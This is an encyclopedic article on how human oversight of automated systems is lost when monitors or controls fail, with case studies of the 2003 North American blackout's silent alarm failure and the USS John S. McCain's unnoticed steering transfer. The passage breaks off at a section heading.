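# Loss of human oversight when a monitoring or control system fails

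## Control loops, monitors and who holds control

Loss of human oversight occurs when the people responsible for an automated system can no longer see what it is doing or can no longer direct it. The system itself may stop or keep running. Software now does much of the moment-to-moment work in power grids, power plants, ships, airliners and driverless taxis. AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves) are a recent addition. People supervise these systems through alarms, displays, consoles and data links, any of which can break, be switched off or be attacked. Engineers and psychologists have studied the problem since the 1960s, mostly under the name "supervisory control", and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

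### The loop and its supervisor

A control loop is a repeating cycle of sensing, deciding, acting and sensing the result. A room thermostat, for example, measures the temperature, compares it with a setting such as 20 degrees, turns the boiler on if the room is too cold, and then measures again. Engineers call this closed-loop control. A heater on a timer is open-loop because it gets no feedback on the room's temperature, so it keeps to its schedule even with the windows open in January.

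A person may also oversee the boiler, choosing the setting, checking the thermometer now and then, and shutting the boiler down if it starts making a strange noise. The best-known account of this arrangement comes from Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, Sheridan (1984) drew it as two nested loops. A computer controls the process in a fast inner loop, and the person supervises the computer in a slower outer loop, often from a distance or with a delay.

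In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a workshop of nine specialists, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) compare supervisory control to managing staff, where a manager gives general instructions and receives summaries. Under their strict definition, the person sets the starting conditions, makes occasional adjustments and receives information, while the computer closes the control loop by itself. They also accept a looser definition, under which the computer only translates commands into detailed actions or condenses data for a screen. The supervisor may be unable to tell the two apart, because everything he or she sees and does passes through the computer.

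The supervisor works in a repeating cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when necessary, and learning from what happened. Interventions can be trivial. In the workshop's simplest example, an elevator operator presses "door open" because a passenger is about to step in while the door is closing automatically. How closely people monitor a system depends on how trustworthy they perceive it to be, which Sheridan and Hennessy point out can differ from how trustworthy it is. Operators also have to judge whether to trust the system's reports about itself, such as its warning lights.

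The elevator operator is *on the loop* because the door closes unless someone stops it. A person *in the loop* has to approve each action before the machine takes it. If the supervisor faints, a machine that needs approval waits, while one that acts unless vetoed carries on. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) complain in *Humanwashing* that many people use the two phrases loosely. In everyday speech, being "in the loop" only means being kept informed, and a company can likewise advertise a human in the loop who receives information and changes nothing. Wilson and colleagues accept the metaphor for Sheridan's machines, which have a real circuit of sensors and actuators, but reject it for software that only issues decisions. Their more useful test is whether the machine needs a positive instruction to act or acts unless someone halts it.

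### Four ways to lose supervision

Supervision can fail because the monitor fails, even if the process being monitored keeps running normally. For example, an alarm program may stop, a sensor may break, or the person on watch may fall asleep.

Human oversight can also fail because the display is wrong. A drone user described a small example in a forum post, *Mavlink-router still sends heartbeat even when disconnected from flight controller*. A cable connected the drone's flight controller to a second onboard computer, which relayed messages to the ground. When the cable link broke, the relay apparently kept sending its own heartbeat signals, which indicate that a system is still present, so the ground station still treated the drone as connected.

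Sometimes the display is accurate but commands do not arrive, or arrive and have no effect. Control can also pass to another person, console or program without the supervisor noticing. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) mentions an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. An absent manager could easily have believed that the software was running the plant.

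Engineers sort the damage into loss of view, where the operator cannot see the true state of the system, and loss of control, where the operator's attempts to command it have no effect. The security organisation MITRE lists the two separately in ATT&CK, its public catalogue of attackers' methods. According to MITRE ATT&CK's *Loss of View* (2020), the operator has to go to the equipment and restart it or run it by hand, even though the physical process may be undisturbed. A temporary blackout that clears when the interference ends has its own entry, MITRE ATT&CK's *Denial of View*. MITRE ATT&CK's *Loss of Control* (2020) covers cases where operators cannot issue any commands even after the interference has subsided.

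Operators can lose view of a system, control of it, or both. In the FrostyGoop incident, attackers replaced the software on industrial devices with an older version that had no monitoring, which MITRE ATT&CK classes as a loss of view. In Ukraine in 2015, attackers locked grid operators out of the controls for their equipment, and crews restored much of the power by hand. According to MITRE ATT&CK, US water utilities lost both view and control in 2026, when attackers changed the passwords on internet-connected controllers. The utilities could no longer monitor or command equipment such as water towers and lift stations. MITRE ATT&CK covers only deliberate attacks, but a broken cable can cause the same two losses.

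### Silent failures and safe ones

When a system fails silently, the absence of alarms looks like normal operation. People are poor at catching such failures. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. Plants therefore install automatic alarms, which leads her to ask "who notices when the alarm system is not working properly".

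Automatic control can also hide a fault in the process itself. Suppose the boiler slowly loses power. The thermostat compensates by running it longer, so the room stays at 20 degrees and nobody notices the fault until the coldest night of the year, when the boiler runs constantly and the temperature still drops. Bainbridge recommends that the automatic system monitor variables for unusual movements as well as for crossed limits, with "alarms on alarms" if necessary. Her general rule is that "automatic systems should fail obviously".

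What the machine does after a failure is a separate matter. A fail-safe system goes to a harmless state. GlobalSpec's *Embedded Systems Dictionary* gives the example of a nuclear plant that shuts down instead of melting down. A fail-operational system keeps working. Beyond that, engineers disagree about the words, and Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, found contradictory definitions across the literature. Their own scheme takes each possible combination of faults, *f*, and gives it a score *o(f)*:

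- *o(f)* = 1 if the system is safe and still does its job;
- *o(f)* = 0 if it is safe and has stopped doing its job, which makes it fail-safe;
- *o(f)* = −1 if it is not safe.

Among the systems that score 1, they reserve "fail-operational" for those that still perform normally and call the rest "fail-degraded". Many other engineers use "fail-operational" for both.

The scoring shows that a label applies only to a particular fault. In their example, an electronic steering system has two motors, and motor A goes limp and no longer pushes on the steering rack. If motor B can supply the full steering force alone, the steering is fail-operational for that fault. If B is weaker but the car can still drive safely, the steering is fail-degraded. Neither label covers a fault that disables both motors, and a single combination that the designers missed invalidates a label for the whole system. Stopping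 can also cause harm. After a 2014 attack on a German steel mill, an uncontrolled shutdown of a blast furnace caused massive damage, according to MITRE ATT&CK. Other drivers must still steer around a car that has pulled over into what the industry calls a minimal risk condition.

The fallback is the person, software or procedure that takes over when the normal arrangement fails. In some vehicles it has to be software. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* that cars at the higher levels of automation operate without a human fallback. Most of the methods they review for faults inside the car begin only once the system has observed or reliably inferred the fault. If the fault goes undetected, these methods never start the fallback, however good it is. Fail-operational design is also in some tension with Bainbridge's rule. She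 warns against machines that degrade gracefully, because a smooth decline is hard to spot. Similarly, a spare that takes over silently leaves the operator unaware that no spare remains. Such a system needs a separate, loud alert that it has used its backup.

### Heartbeats and watchdogs

Systems usually guard against silent failures by having each healthy component send a regular signal, called a heartbeat. A timer, called a watchdog, triggers a preset action if the signal does not arrive. GlobalSpec gives the example of the space shuttle, where a watchdog checked that a computer had produced its engine calculations every 18 milliseconds and, if it had not, switched to a backup that was already running.

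A machine might send one heartbeat a second to a control room, where an alarm sounds after three are missed. If the last heartbeat arrives at second 10, the alarm sounds at second 13. The machine may have failed at any point between seconds 10 and 11, so operators learn of the failure two to three seconds late. A vehicle travelling at 50 km/h covers about 40 metres in three seconds.

Why not raise the alarm sooner? Because networks lose messages from healthy machines. Suppose that each heartbeat has a 1% chance of going astray, independently of the others. A day contains 86,400 heartbeats, which gives the following trade:

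| Misses before the alarm | Delay after a real failure | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 to 2 seconds | about 9 a day |
| 3 | 2 to 3 seconds | one every 12 days |
| 4 | 3 to 4 seconds | one every 3 years |

On real networks, delays and losses come in clusters. Wang, Schiller and Chiasserini (2026), in *Which $\Diamond \mathcal{P}$ Algorithm is Suitable for You?*, recorded heartbeats for 24 hours at a time between machines in Sweden, Poland and Belgium and replayed them through ten detection methods. The machines sent ten heartbeats a second and none crashed. When methods had to react within half a second, the best one raised a false alarm about once every three minutes. Allowing two seconds cut that to about once every 80 minutes, a 28-fold improvement. If losses were independent, waiting for about 20 missing heartbeats instead of five would have reduced false alarms far more. In one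 recording, the heartbeats from a machine that had not crashed stopped for 219.7 seconds. No practical timeout would have covered that gap, and no method can avoid the underlying problem that an observer receiving no heartbeats cannot tell a crashed machine from a slow one.

Drone software shows how engineers handle this trade-off. MAVLink is a widely used messaging standard for drones. Under its *Heartbeat/Connection Protocol*, components on a radio link typically send one heartbeat message a second and treat the other side as disconnected after four or five are missed.

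The opposite error is a heartbeat that continues after the component has stopped working. This happens easily because programmers often give the heartbeat its own small routine, which keeps running when the main program freezes, so a heartbeat sometimes shows only that its sender is running. MAVSDK's *Heartbeat Watchdog* describes how a software library for controlling drones keeps sending heartbeats even if the application around it has hung. The library's developers added a "deadman timer" that stops the heartbeats unless the application keeps resetting it, but the timer is off by default. It also helps only if the reset comes from a part of the program that stops when the program is in trouble.

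### What automation leaves to people

A person who receives the watchdog's alarm has to be able to act on it. Bainbridge's paper, which deals mainly with industrial process plants, is the classic argument that automation undermines this ability. Designers tend to see operators as unreliable, so they automate what they can. Operators keep the tasks that designers could not work out how to automate, along with the duty to take over when something goes wrong. These interventions are rare and hard, and automation has removed the easy daily work that used to keep operators in practice.

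Bainbridge describes how automation leaves operators less prepared to take over. Manual skill fades without use, so a formerly expert operator may overcorrect, make the process oscillate around its target, and be unable to tell whether the fault or their own actions are causing the oscillation. Knowledge of the plant fades too, since people retrieve best what they use often and do not retain classroom teaching without practice. Operators also need time to build a sense of what the process is currently doing. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do this, but an operator responding to an alarm does not have that time. And because a takeover usually means that something unusual is happening, it calls for more skill than normal running does. Bainbridge also suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual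 operators, which the next generation would not have.

People who mostly watch automation lose track of its state and lose skill at the task, and must then suddenly take over. This is called the out-of-the-loop problem.

Bainbridge's paper argues from a handful of earlier studies and from experience of control rooms. It reports no experiment of its own, so the size of the effect has to be estimated from later work on takeovers. Her remedy is practice, and she describes a consequence as perhaps the final irony: the most successful automated systems, where people hardly ever need to step in, may need the most spending on training. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, interpret an irony in Bainbridge's sense as a solution that makes the problem bigger, and extend the idea to training and written procedures. Bainbridge had already seen part of this. Nobody can simulate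 an unknown fault, and she found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence.

### Questions for every case

If nothing signals the loss of oversight, the time that matters runs from the failure until someone happens to notice it, and the fallback is idle throughout.

When a monitoring or control system fails, the machine may by default stop, hold its last setting, follow a stored plan or continue what it was doing. Any of these can be harmless or dangerous, depending on where it happens.

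Who held control? The honest answer is sometimes nobody, or a person who did not know it.

Bainbridge roughly groups failures by how much time there is to respond. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine should do it automatically. Where the process can go without intervention for several minutes, a person can work out what is happening and act. Where a failure unfolds within seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable. If engineers cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she concludes that nobody should build the plant.

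Bainbridge suggested that operators practise the fallback by running the process by hand for a short period in every shift. Where that suggestion was "laughable", she wrote, they must have a simulator.

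## The 2003 North American blackout and the alarms that stopped

On 14 August 2003 the alarm program in an Ohio control room stopped working, and the operators did not realise it for about an hour and a half. By then the power grid around Cleveland was failing. The blackout began just after 4 p.m. and affected an estimated 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario. Parts of the United States had no power for four days. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) reconstructs the afternoon almost minute by minute.

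The control room belonged to FirstEnergy, a utility serving Cleveland, Akron and the surrounding region. Its operators monitored and controlled their equipment through a set of programs called an energy management system (EMS). The base layer of an EMS, SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), collects readings from substations every few seconds and carries commands back. The alarm program checks those readings and alerts operators when, for example, a switch opens or a voltage drops below its limit. A person cannot follow all the readings at once, so operators wait for alarms.

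Many control rooms also run a state estimator, which combines the measurements with a mathematical model of the network to estimate the voltage and power flow throughout it. A second program, contingency analysis, uses these results to test what would happen if one more line or power plant failed. Operators must keep the grid able to survive any single such failure. Industry rules at the time gave them 30 minutes to restore that ability if they lost it.

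FirstEnergy did not routinely run contingency analysis. The Midwest ISO (MISO), the regional "reliability coordinator" for FirstEnergy and its neighbours, was supposed to provide a wider view of the grid.

### The coordinator loses its estimator

MISO's tools failed two hours before FirstEnergy's alarms did. At about 12:15 its state estimator produced a result that differed greatly from the measurements, because the model still included a line that had gone out of service. An analyst switched off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes, corrected the line's status and had a good result by 13:00. The analyst then went to lunch, having forgotten to switch the trigger back on.

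MISO staff noticed at about 14:40 and restored the automatic runs, but the estimator failed again. A tree had knocked out another line, Stuart-Atlanta in southern Ohio, at 14:02, and the model did not include that outage either. At 15:09 a MISO operator mistakenly told the engineer working on the problem that the line was in service, and the engineer spent another 20 minutes trying to get a solution with the line modelled that way. MISO then called PJM, the neighbouring coordinator, and learned that the line was out. The estimator solved at 15:41 and was back in full automatic operation at 16:04, two minutes before the cascade began. The Task Force found that the loss of Stuart-Atlanta had no significant electrical effect on FirstEnergy's grid, so it mattered only because it kept MISO's estimator from working.

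MISO had a backup tool that monitored selected groups of lines. *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, a report by NERC, the industry's reliability council, attributes the tool's failure to its data source, a shared outage list that utilities did not have to update in real time. Some updated it once a day. With current data, the tool would have shown a danger on FirstEnergy's grid as early as 15:10.

### A program stuck in a loop

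The last valid alarm reached FirstEnergy's operators at 14:14. Nobody knew why the alarms had stopped until about eight weeks after the blackout, when engineers from GE Energy, which made the software, and outside consultants reproduced the failure in a laboratory. They had to search roughly a million lines of alarm code and insert delays while feeding the program alarms, according to The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug*.

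Investigators found a race condition, a fault in which the outcome depends on the exact timing of two processes that share data. A coding error in FirstEnergy's system let two processes write to the same data structure at once, and the corrupted data sent the alarm program into an infinite loop. The processes were like two clerks keeping a single list of messages, where each message ends with a note of where to find the next. Normally one clerk waits while the other writes. If both write at the same moment, message 7 may point to message 8 and message 8 back to message 7, so anyone following the list will keep rereading the same two messages.

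The window for this collision lasted milliseconds. Mike Unum, a manager at GE Energy, told The Register that the software had run for more than three million hours (about 340 years for a single installation) without triggering the bug, and doubted that more testing would have found it. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at SRI International, objected that makers of critical systems were ignoring a large body of research on how to build robust software. Both can be right, and the bug was very hard to find by testing. But FirstEnergy's staff told the investigators that the alarm program had failed before for other reasons, so the utility had reason to plan for losing it, whatever the fault.

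SCADA and the alarm program did separate jobs, so SCADA kept collecting accurate readings after the alarms stopped. These readings appeared on the operators' displays and went to MISO and to American Electric Power (AEP), a neighbouring utility. They also queued up for the alarm program, which was no longer processing them, until they overflowed its memory buffers. Operators could still open and close switches remotely, so they kept almost all their control over the grid despite losing part of their view of it. To make up for the missing alarms, they would have had to page through many separate displays continuously, which they had no reason to do.

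### The backup fails and the restart changes nothing

Remote terminals at some substations failed between 14:20 and 14:25. The main server hosting the alarm program failed at 14:41, probably because of the growing queues. The system automatically switched to a standby server, as designed, but transferred the alarm program in its stalled state. The standby server failed at 14:54.

The system automatically paged FirstEnergy's computer support staff after each of these failures. They began working on the problem but did not tell the control room. At 15:08 they finished a "warm reboot" of the main server, and its startup checks confirmed that all the expected processes were running. The support staff concluded that they had fixed the problem. But the alarm program, though running, was still stuck, and nobody asked the operators whether they were receiving alarms.

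Both servers were down from 14:54 to 15:08 and again from 15:46 to 15:59. Screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds could take up to 59 seconds. Some paper charts on the wall kept scrolling while their pens drew a flat line at the last valid reading, and the Task Force found no sign that any operator noticed.

### Three lines and a dozen phone calls

FirstEnergy then lost three of the high-voltage (345-kilovolt) lines that brought power to Cleveland and Akron. Each touched a tree, short-circuited and "tripped", meaning protective equipment disconnected it.

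| Line | Time of loss | Load, as share of emergency rating | When FirstEnergy's operators knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harding-Chamberlin | 15:05:41 | 44% | Disputed: soon after 15:36, or after the blackout |
| Hanna-Juniper | 15:32:03 | 88% | By 15:56 |
| Star-South Canton | 15:41:35 | 93% | 15:45 |

MISO also missed the loss of the Harding-Chamberlin line when it happened. It received data showing that switches on the line had opened, but its software did not connect those switches to a line outage. MISO discovered the trip that evening while going through its logs.

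People outside the control room kept calling with evidence of a problem. At 14:32 AEP called about the Star-South Canton line, which the two companies shared, because it had briefly tripped and reconnected at 14:27. FirstEnergy's operator had no alarm and saw nothing wrong. Operators discussed the call at 14:51 but did not pursue it. AEP called again at 15:19 with confirmation from equipment at its substation, and the operator replied that without alarms there was no problem. A minute later AEP's staff decided to treat the substation reading as a "fluke".

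More calls came in from 15:35. Power plant operators reported voltage spikes, and one at the Perry nuclear plant said, "I know something ain't right". MISO called about an overload. FirstEnergy's operators began to suspect trouble, but one thought it must be "somebody else's problem". The computer support staff first heard about the alarms at 15:42, when an operator told them that nothing was updating and that they had "something seriously sick".

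Even then, FirstEnergy's operators did not understand what was happening. At 15:45 a tree-trimming crew reported that they had just seen a line short-circuit against a tree, but they named the wrong line. The operator checked that line, saw power flowing normally, and was more confused than before. At 15:46 Perry called a third time to say that the plant was close to shutting down. At 15:48 FirstEnergy began sending people to substations because operators doubted their instruments. When PJM called at 15:56 to warn that another line, Sammis-Star, was overloaded, FirstEnergy could not confirm it and still thought the main trouble was at AEP.

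Meanwhile, power that had been reaching Cleveland on the lost lines shifted onto smaller 138-kilovolt lines, which heated up, sagged and short-circuited in turn. Sixteen of them eventually failed. At 16:05:57 Sammis-Star tripped at more than 120% of its rating, this time without touching a tree. Its protective equipment measured low voltage and very high current and reacted as if there were a short circuit. Failures then spread beyond Ohio, and by 16:12 parts of the northeastern grid had split into separate islands. NERC concluded that after Sammis-Star tripped, the equipment then installed could have done little or nothing to stop the cascade.

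### Why operators took silence for calm

By the Task Force's times, 88 minutes passed between the last alarm and the operator's call to computer support. NERC gives the delay as more than 90 minutes and partly blames the operators, because scores of routine alarms would normally have printed out in that time. The silence was a strong clue. As a rough calculation, if routine alarms arrived at random, on average once every two minutes, the chance of a 15-minute gap starting at any given moment would be about 1 in 1,800. Real alarms cluster, so long gaps would be more likely than this, but even a simple timer that flagged unusual quiet could have alerted the operators long before the first line tripped at 15:05.

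FirstEnergy had no such timer. The absence of alarms matched what its staff expected, because they did not consider the afternoon's low voltages unusual for a day of high demand.

The operators checked each warning against the alarm program, which had failed. When a caller reported a trip, the operator would look for an alarm, find none, and conclude that the caller was wrong. FirstEnergy also had no map board, the wall-sized diagram that shows in many control rooms which lines are in service, so nothing else in the room showed the operators that lines were out.

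The clues were also scattered among several people. The operator responsible for voltages sat across the hall from those handling the transmission lines. They kept separate handwritten logs and had no systematic briefing at shift changes. One log has a 14:14 entry about the loss of alarms, but the Task Force could not tell whether the operator wrote it then or added it later. It found no sign that he had mentioned the loss to anyone.

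### Could cutting off part of Cleveland have stopped it?

Operators can relieve an overloaded grid by disconnecting customers, which they call load shedding. The Task Force concluded that shedding 1,500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron before Sammis-Star tripped would have prevented the blackout. In its simulation, this cut the load on Sammis-Star from 120% of its rating to 101% and raised the voltage at the nearby Star substation from 90.8% of normal to 95.9%, just above the 95% minimum. FirstEnergy was supplying about 12,080 megawatts at 15:00, so it would have had to cut off about an eighth of its demand. The blackout interrupted 61,800 megawatts.

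The Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* led with this finding, which is sound as a statement about electricity, but it is less clear that FirstEnergy could have shed enough load in time. The control room had 24 minutes between an operator's report of the malfunctioning computers and the loss of the Sammis-Star line. FirstEnergy had few switches for disconnecting customers remotely, and its written plan, designed for energy shortages, involved calling out staff to do the switching. The load it needed to shed also grew quickly as more lines failed. Northern Ohio had no automatic equipment to shed load when voltage fell, though some other regions did.

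Starting earlier would have made the job easier, but FirstEnergy needed its alarms to do that. Other remedies looked less effective. AEP and PJM were arranging to cut 350 megawatts of power trades across the region, but such cuts usually need 30 to 60 minutes to take effect, and later analysis showed that they would hardly have helped. NERC suggested that operators who knew about the first outage could have considered reconnecting Harding-Chamberlin as an emergency measure. The Task Force doubted that this would have worked because the tree was still there.

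### Trees, alarms and the people in the room

NERC set a strict test for what counted as a cause. Each cause had to be a necessary link in the chain, and together the causes had to be sufficient to produce the blackout. Five of the nine that passed concern FirstEnergy's blindness:

- It had nothing to detect a failure of the alarm program.
- Computer support staff did not tell operators about the failure.
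- They did not test the alarms after the restart.
- Operators had no other easy way to see the whole system.
- FirstEnergy had no effective contingency analysis.

Another cause was overgrown trees, and the remaining three were weaknesses at MISO and PJM. NERC refused to list the alarm processor's failure as a cause, or to blame a tree, because it wanted to identify the decisions people and organisations had made.

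Of these factors, the trees most plausibly started the blackout. All three high-voltage lines were operating within their emergency ratings and would almost certainly have stayed in service if the ground beneath them had been cleared, even though FirstEnergy's alarm program would still have failed. Clearing the trees would not have removed every danger, though. NERC found that voltages around Cleveland were so low that losing the Perry plant might have caused a collapse by itself.

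With working alarms, FirstEnergy's operators would have learned of the first line trip at 15:05, an hour before the cascade, but it is uncertain what they would have done with that hour. The alarms were still working when the 597-megawatt generator Eastlake 5 shut down at 13:31, and FirstEnergy did not check whether its grid could survive another loss. Its operators had no simulator training and had never been through a major disturbance. After 15:42, when they knew something was badly wrong, they did not declare an emergency or shed any load. The second line failed 26 minutes after the first, within the 30 minutes the rules allowed for recovery. Working alarms would have given FirstEnergy a reasonable chance of stopping the blackout, but its operators would have needed to be better prepared to use it.

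### The rules that followed

In 2003 the industry's reliability standards were voluntary. The Task Force's first recommendation was to make them mandatory, with penalties for violations. Congress passed the necessary law in 2005, and NERC's standards became enforceable in 2007.

A rule aimed at FirstEnergy's type of failure did not take effect until 2018, when NERC's standard TOP-010 began requiring transmission operators to have a monitor that notifies control room staff if the alarm processor fails. A companion standard, IRO-018, applies the same requirement to reliability coordinators. Whether such a monitor would have worked in 2003 depends on what it checked. The startup checks at 15:08 only confirmed that processes were running. A monitor that regularly sent a test alarm through the program and checked that it came out would have caught the fault at its next test.

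Another standard, EOP-008, covers the loss of a whole control centre. Operators must have a backup and a written plan that covers how to move to it within two hours and what to do in the meantime. NERC (2017) asked federal regulators to approve a revised version. Two hours would have been too long for FirstEnergy, since the cascade began 1 hour and 52 minutes after the last alarm. A backup would also not help if it copied the fault, as FirstEnergy's standby server did.

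The industry has also considered losing both the main and the backup systems. NATF's *Bulk Electric Systems Operations absent Energy Management System* (2017) describes a "spare tire" approach, in which utilities prepare to keep the grid running without either. An attack might disable both systems, as might a software fault they share.

A third standard, EOP-004, requires utilities to report serious events, including the loss of monitoring or control for 30 minutes or more. ReliabilityFirst (2018), which oversees reliability in a region including Ohio, reviewed 107 EMS outages using these reports. Some involved a complete loss of monitoring and control, while others affected only a tool such as the state estimator. A revision that took effect in April 2019 made clear that only a complete loss requires a report.

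Under the revised wording, FirstEnergy would probably not have had to report its alarm failure as a loss of monitoring, because its SCADA was still collecting data and its operators could still control equipment. MISO's estimator outage, which lasted nearly four hours, would not have qualified either. Utilities can report partial losses through a separate voluntary programme.

### How often control rooms lose these tools

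Utilities reported 521 losses of EMS functions through that programme between October 2013 and April 2019, or about one every four days. NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations for Loss of EMS Functions (2018–2020)* (2021) breaks down 220 events from an overlapping period, each lasting at least 30 minutes:

| Function lost | Events | Share |
|---|---|---|
| State estimator or contingency analysis | 103 | 47% |
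| SCADA | 77 | 35% |
| Substation units that relay readings and commands | 25 | 11% |
| Data links between control centres | 13 | 6% |
| Automatic control of generators | 2 | 1% |

About one in ten transmission owners and operators reported an event each year. The median outage lasted 60 minutes in 2018 and 2019 and 62.5 minutes in 2020. FirstEnergy lost all three of its high-voltage lines within 36 minutes, so outages of that length are long enough to matter. The median excludes outages shorter than half an hour, so it overstates how long a typical failure lasts.

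None of the 220 events led to the loss of a generator, a transmission line or any customer's supply, which is good evidence that a grid can usually run for an hour with impaired supervision. Most of the time nothing else goes wrong during that hour, and operators who know that a tool is down can ask neighbours for help or send people to substations. The 2003 blackout needed a silent failure, a strained grid and a series of line trips together, so a few years of harmless outages are weak evidence of how often that combination will occur. The American Public Power Association (2026) also reported NERC's finding that the grid ran reliably in 2025 but that new risks were reducing its margin for error.

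The number of reported events fell from 88 in 2018 to 74 in 2019 and 58 in 2020. NERC partly credits utilities that hired round-the-clock support teams, but it also thinks the new reporting rule led many to stop reporting partial losses. The numbers are small, but the breakdown suggests that much of the apparent improvement came from the change in reporting. Reports of lost estimators and contingency analysis fell by 60% over the two years, while reports of lost SCADA, which are more likely to remain mandatory, rose from 24 in 2019 to 30 in 2020. The new rule did not apply in several Canadian provinces, and Canadian coordinators' reports of lost estimators rose from three to seven to eight over the three years.

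NERC analysed 203 events and found a root cause for 135 of them. About half of those causes involved management and organisation, such as planning a job without including everyone it might affect, and another 27% involved design and engineering. In one case, a network team doing maintenance remotely from home cut off the control room's view of the grid. The work also broke the team's own connection, so they did not see what they had done. Nobody had invited the operators to the call, where they could have reported the problem immediately. FirstEnergy's support staff and operators had similarly failed to talk to each other.

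Communication faults were a contributing cause 69 times and software failures 56 times. In 36 events, NERC recorded an error that staff had no means of detecting, often because nobody had set up an alarm for it. For instance, some alarm systems did not account for SCADA readings that had stopped updating or for old estimator results, so operators could be making decisions based on outdated information about the grid. These counts include only failures that someone eventually noticed, so they omit any tool that failed silently and recovered before anyone looked.

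## USS John S. McCain and Royal Majesty: crews misled at the helm

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the helmsman of the US Navy destroyer USS John S. McCain reported that the ship would no longer steer. About three minutes later it turned across the bow of a tanker, the Alnic MC, in the crowded Singapore Strait. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) that the steering had worked throughout, but control of it had moved from the helmsman's console to the one beside it.

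The McCain's crew responded to a failure that had not happened, whereas the operators in Ohio in 2003 had missed a real one. The case of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which ran aground off Massachusetts in 1995, is closer to the Ohio case. The ship had stopped receiving satellite positions about 33 hours before the grounding, but its officers kept trusting the display.

### Five places to steer from

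In 2016 technicians replaced the McCain's traditional controls with touch screens, part of a system made by Northrop Grumman. The Navy wanted smaller bridge crews, and the new system could work with as few as three people on watch, according to Miller, Rose and colleagues, who investigated the collision for the news organisation ProPublica.

Sailors could steer from any of five stations. The helm and the "lee helm" were side by side on the bridge, two more stations were elsewhere on the bridge, and the fifth, aft steering, was near the steering machinery at the back of the ship. The helmsman could handle both steering and speed, or leave speed to the lee helmsman. Only one station could control the steering at a time. Each of the two propellers had its own control, so transferring speed control to another station took two steps.

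In the normal, computer-assisted mode, transferring steering from one station to another required sailors at both to press a button. In "backup manual" mode, sailors at any other station could take control at any time without the helmsman's agreement. This was meant to let sailors elsewhere start steering immediately if an attack destroyed the bridge.

The only sign of a transfer on the helmsman's screen was a small box naming the station in control, in green text slightly larger than 12-point type. An alarm at the console losing control would have alerted the helmsman to the transfer without slowing an emergency takeover.

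The Navy's written guidance treated computer-assisted mode as normal. But crews of the McCain and similar ships commonly used backup manual, according to Soule's *HRO 9k Collision at Sea*, a digest of the official reports. The McCain's captain had come to distrust the automated functions. The system had issued 63 alerts that August, most of them about steering and most quickly cleared, and two other captains had agreed with him that its automation was too complex for crowded waters. Another false alarm at about 04:35 led him to order the helmsman to switch to backup manual, which removed the safeguard against a one-sided transfer of steering control.

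### From the lost wheel to the collision

At 05:19 the McCain was overtaking the Alnic MC at about twice the tanker's speed. The captain saw the helmsman struggling to steer and adjust speed at once, and ordered the lee helmsman to take over the speed. The helmsman had joined the Navy that February and had steered the ship alone only six times. The crew had not discussed this handover beforehand and had rarely practised it.

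According to the U.S. Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*, steering moved to the lee helm at 05:20:39, and control of the left propeller followed eight seconds later. (Soule, in *HRO 9j Collision at Sea*, says the propeller moved first.) Nobody has established who transferred the steering. The helmsman, the lee helmsman and their supervisor all denied touching any control that could have transferred it. The NTSB thought that someone at the lee helm had probably taken it by mistake. Investigators ruled out a malfunction after inspecting and testing the equipment and checking the system's digital logs.

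The helmsman turned the wheel slightly left, then slightly right, and the ship did not respond. He called out a loss of steering, as his training required. His conclusion was reasonable because he could not tell from the wheel whether the rudder had broken or another console was controlling it.

The transfer had also centred the rudder. The helmsman had been holding it one to four degrees to the right to counter a current, so the ship now began to turn left. The Alnic MC was about 530 metres away.

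The crew responded as if the machinery had failed. They switched to the spare steering units, which made no difference because the first pair were working. They also sent sailors to aft steering and turned on the lights that signal that a ship cannot manoeuvre.

At 05:22:04 the lee helm gained control of the right propeller as well, and a second later the captain ordered the ship to slow to 10 knots (nautical miles per hour). Normally the two throttles were linked, or "ganged", so moving one moved both, but transferring the propellers one at a time had unlinked them. The lee helmsman slowed only the left propeller, and the right one kept driving the ship at full speed for more than a minute, pushing the bow further left.

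The Navy's course readings show that the ship turned about 12 degrees between 05:21 and 05:22, with the rudder centred and the propellers matched. In the 56 seconds after control of the second propeller moved to the lee helm, with the rudder still centred, it turned another 22 degrees, nearly twice as fast. Displays around the bridge showed the propeller speeds, but nobody noticed the mismatch. The captain saw that the rudder was centred and could not understand why the ship was turning. He and his second-in-command concentrated on the steering, which had given them trouble for months.

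Steering then changed hands three times in 26 seconds:

| Time | Station taking control | What the crew was trying to do |
|---|---|---|
| 05:20:39 | Lee helm | Hand over speed, while leaving steering at the helm |
| 05:23:01 | Aft steering | Follow the bridge's order to take over |
| 05:23:16 | Helm | Send steering aft, using a button that did the opposite |
| 05:23:27 | Aft steering | Take over again |

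At the last transfer, the controls in aft steering were set to 33 degrees left, and nobody there had checked them first. The rudder swung about 15 degrees left before the sailors reversed it. By 05:23:44 they had almost stopped the turn, but the tanker's bow hit the destroyer 14 seconds later. According to the Washington Examiner's *‘30 seconds’*, the McCain could have avoided the collision until about half a minute before impact. The rudder swung the wrong way at about that time.

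The McCain's crew did not warn the tanker by radio or whistle. The tanker's crew assumed the fast, agile warship was deliberately passing between vessels. "This guy thinks he can cut through," someone said in a bridge recording quoted in Navy Times' *New report blames Big Navy for fatal collision* (2019).

### The red button

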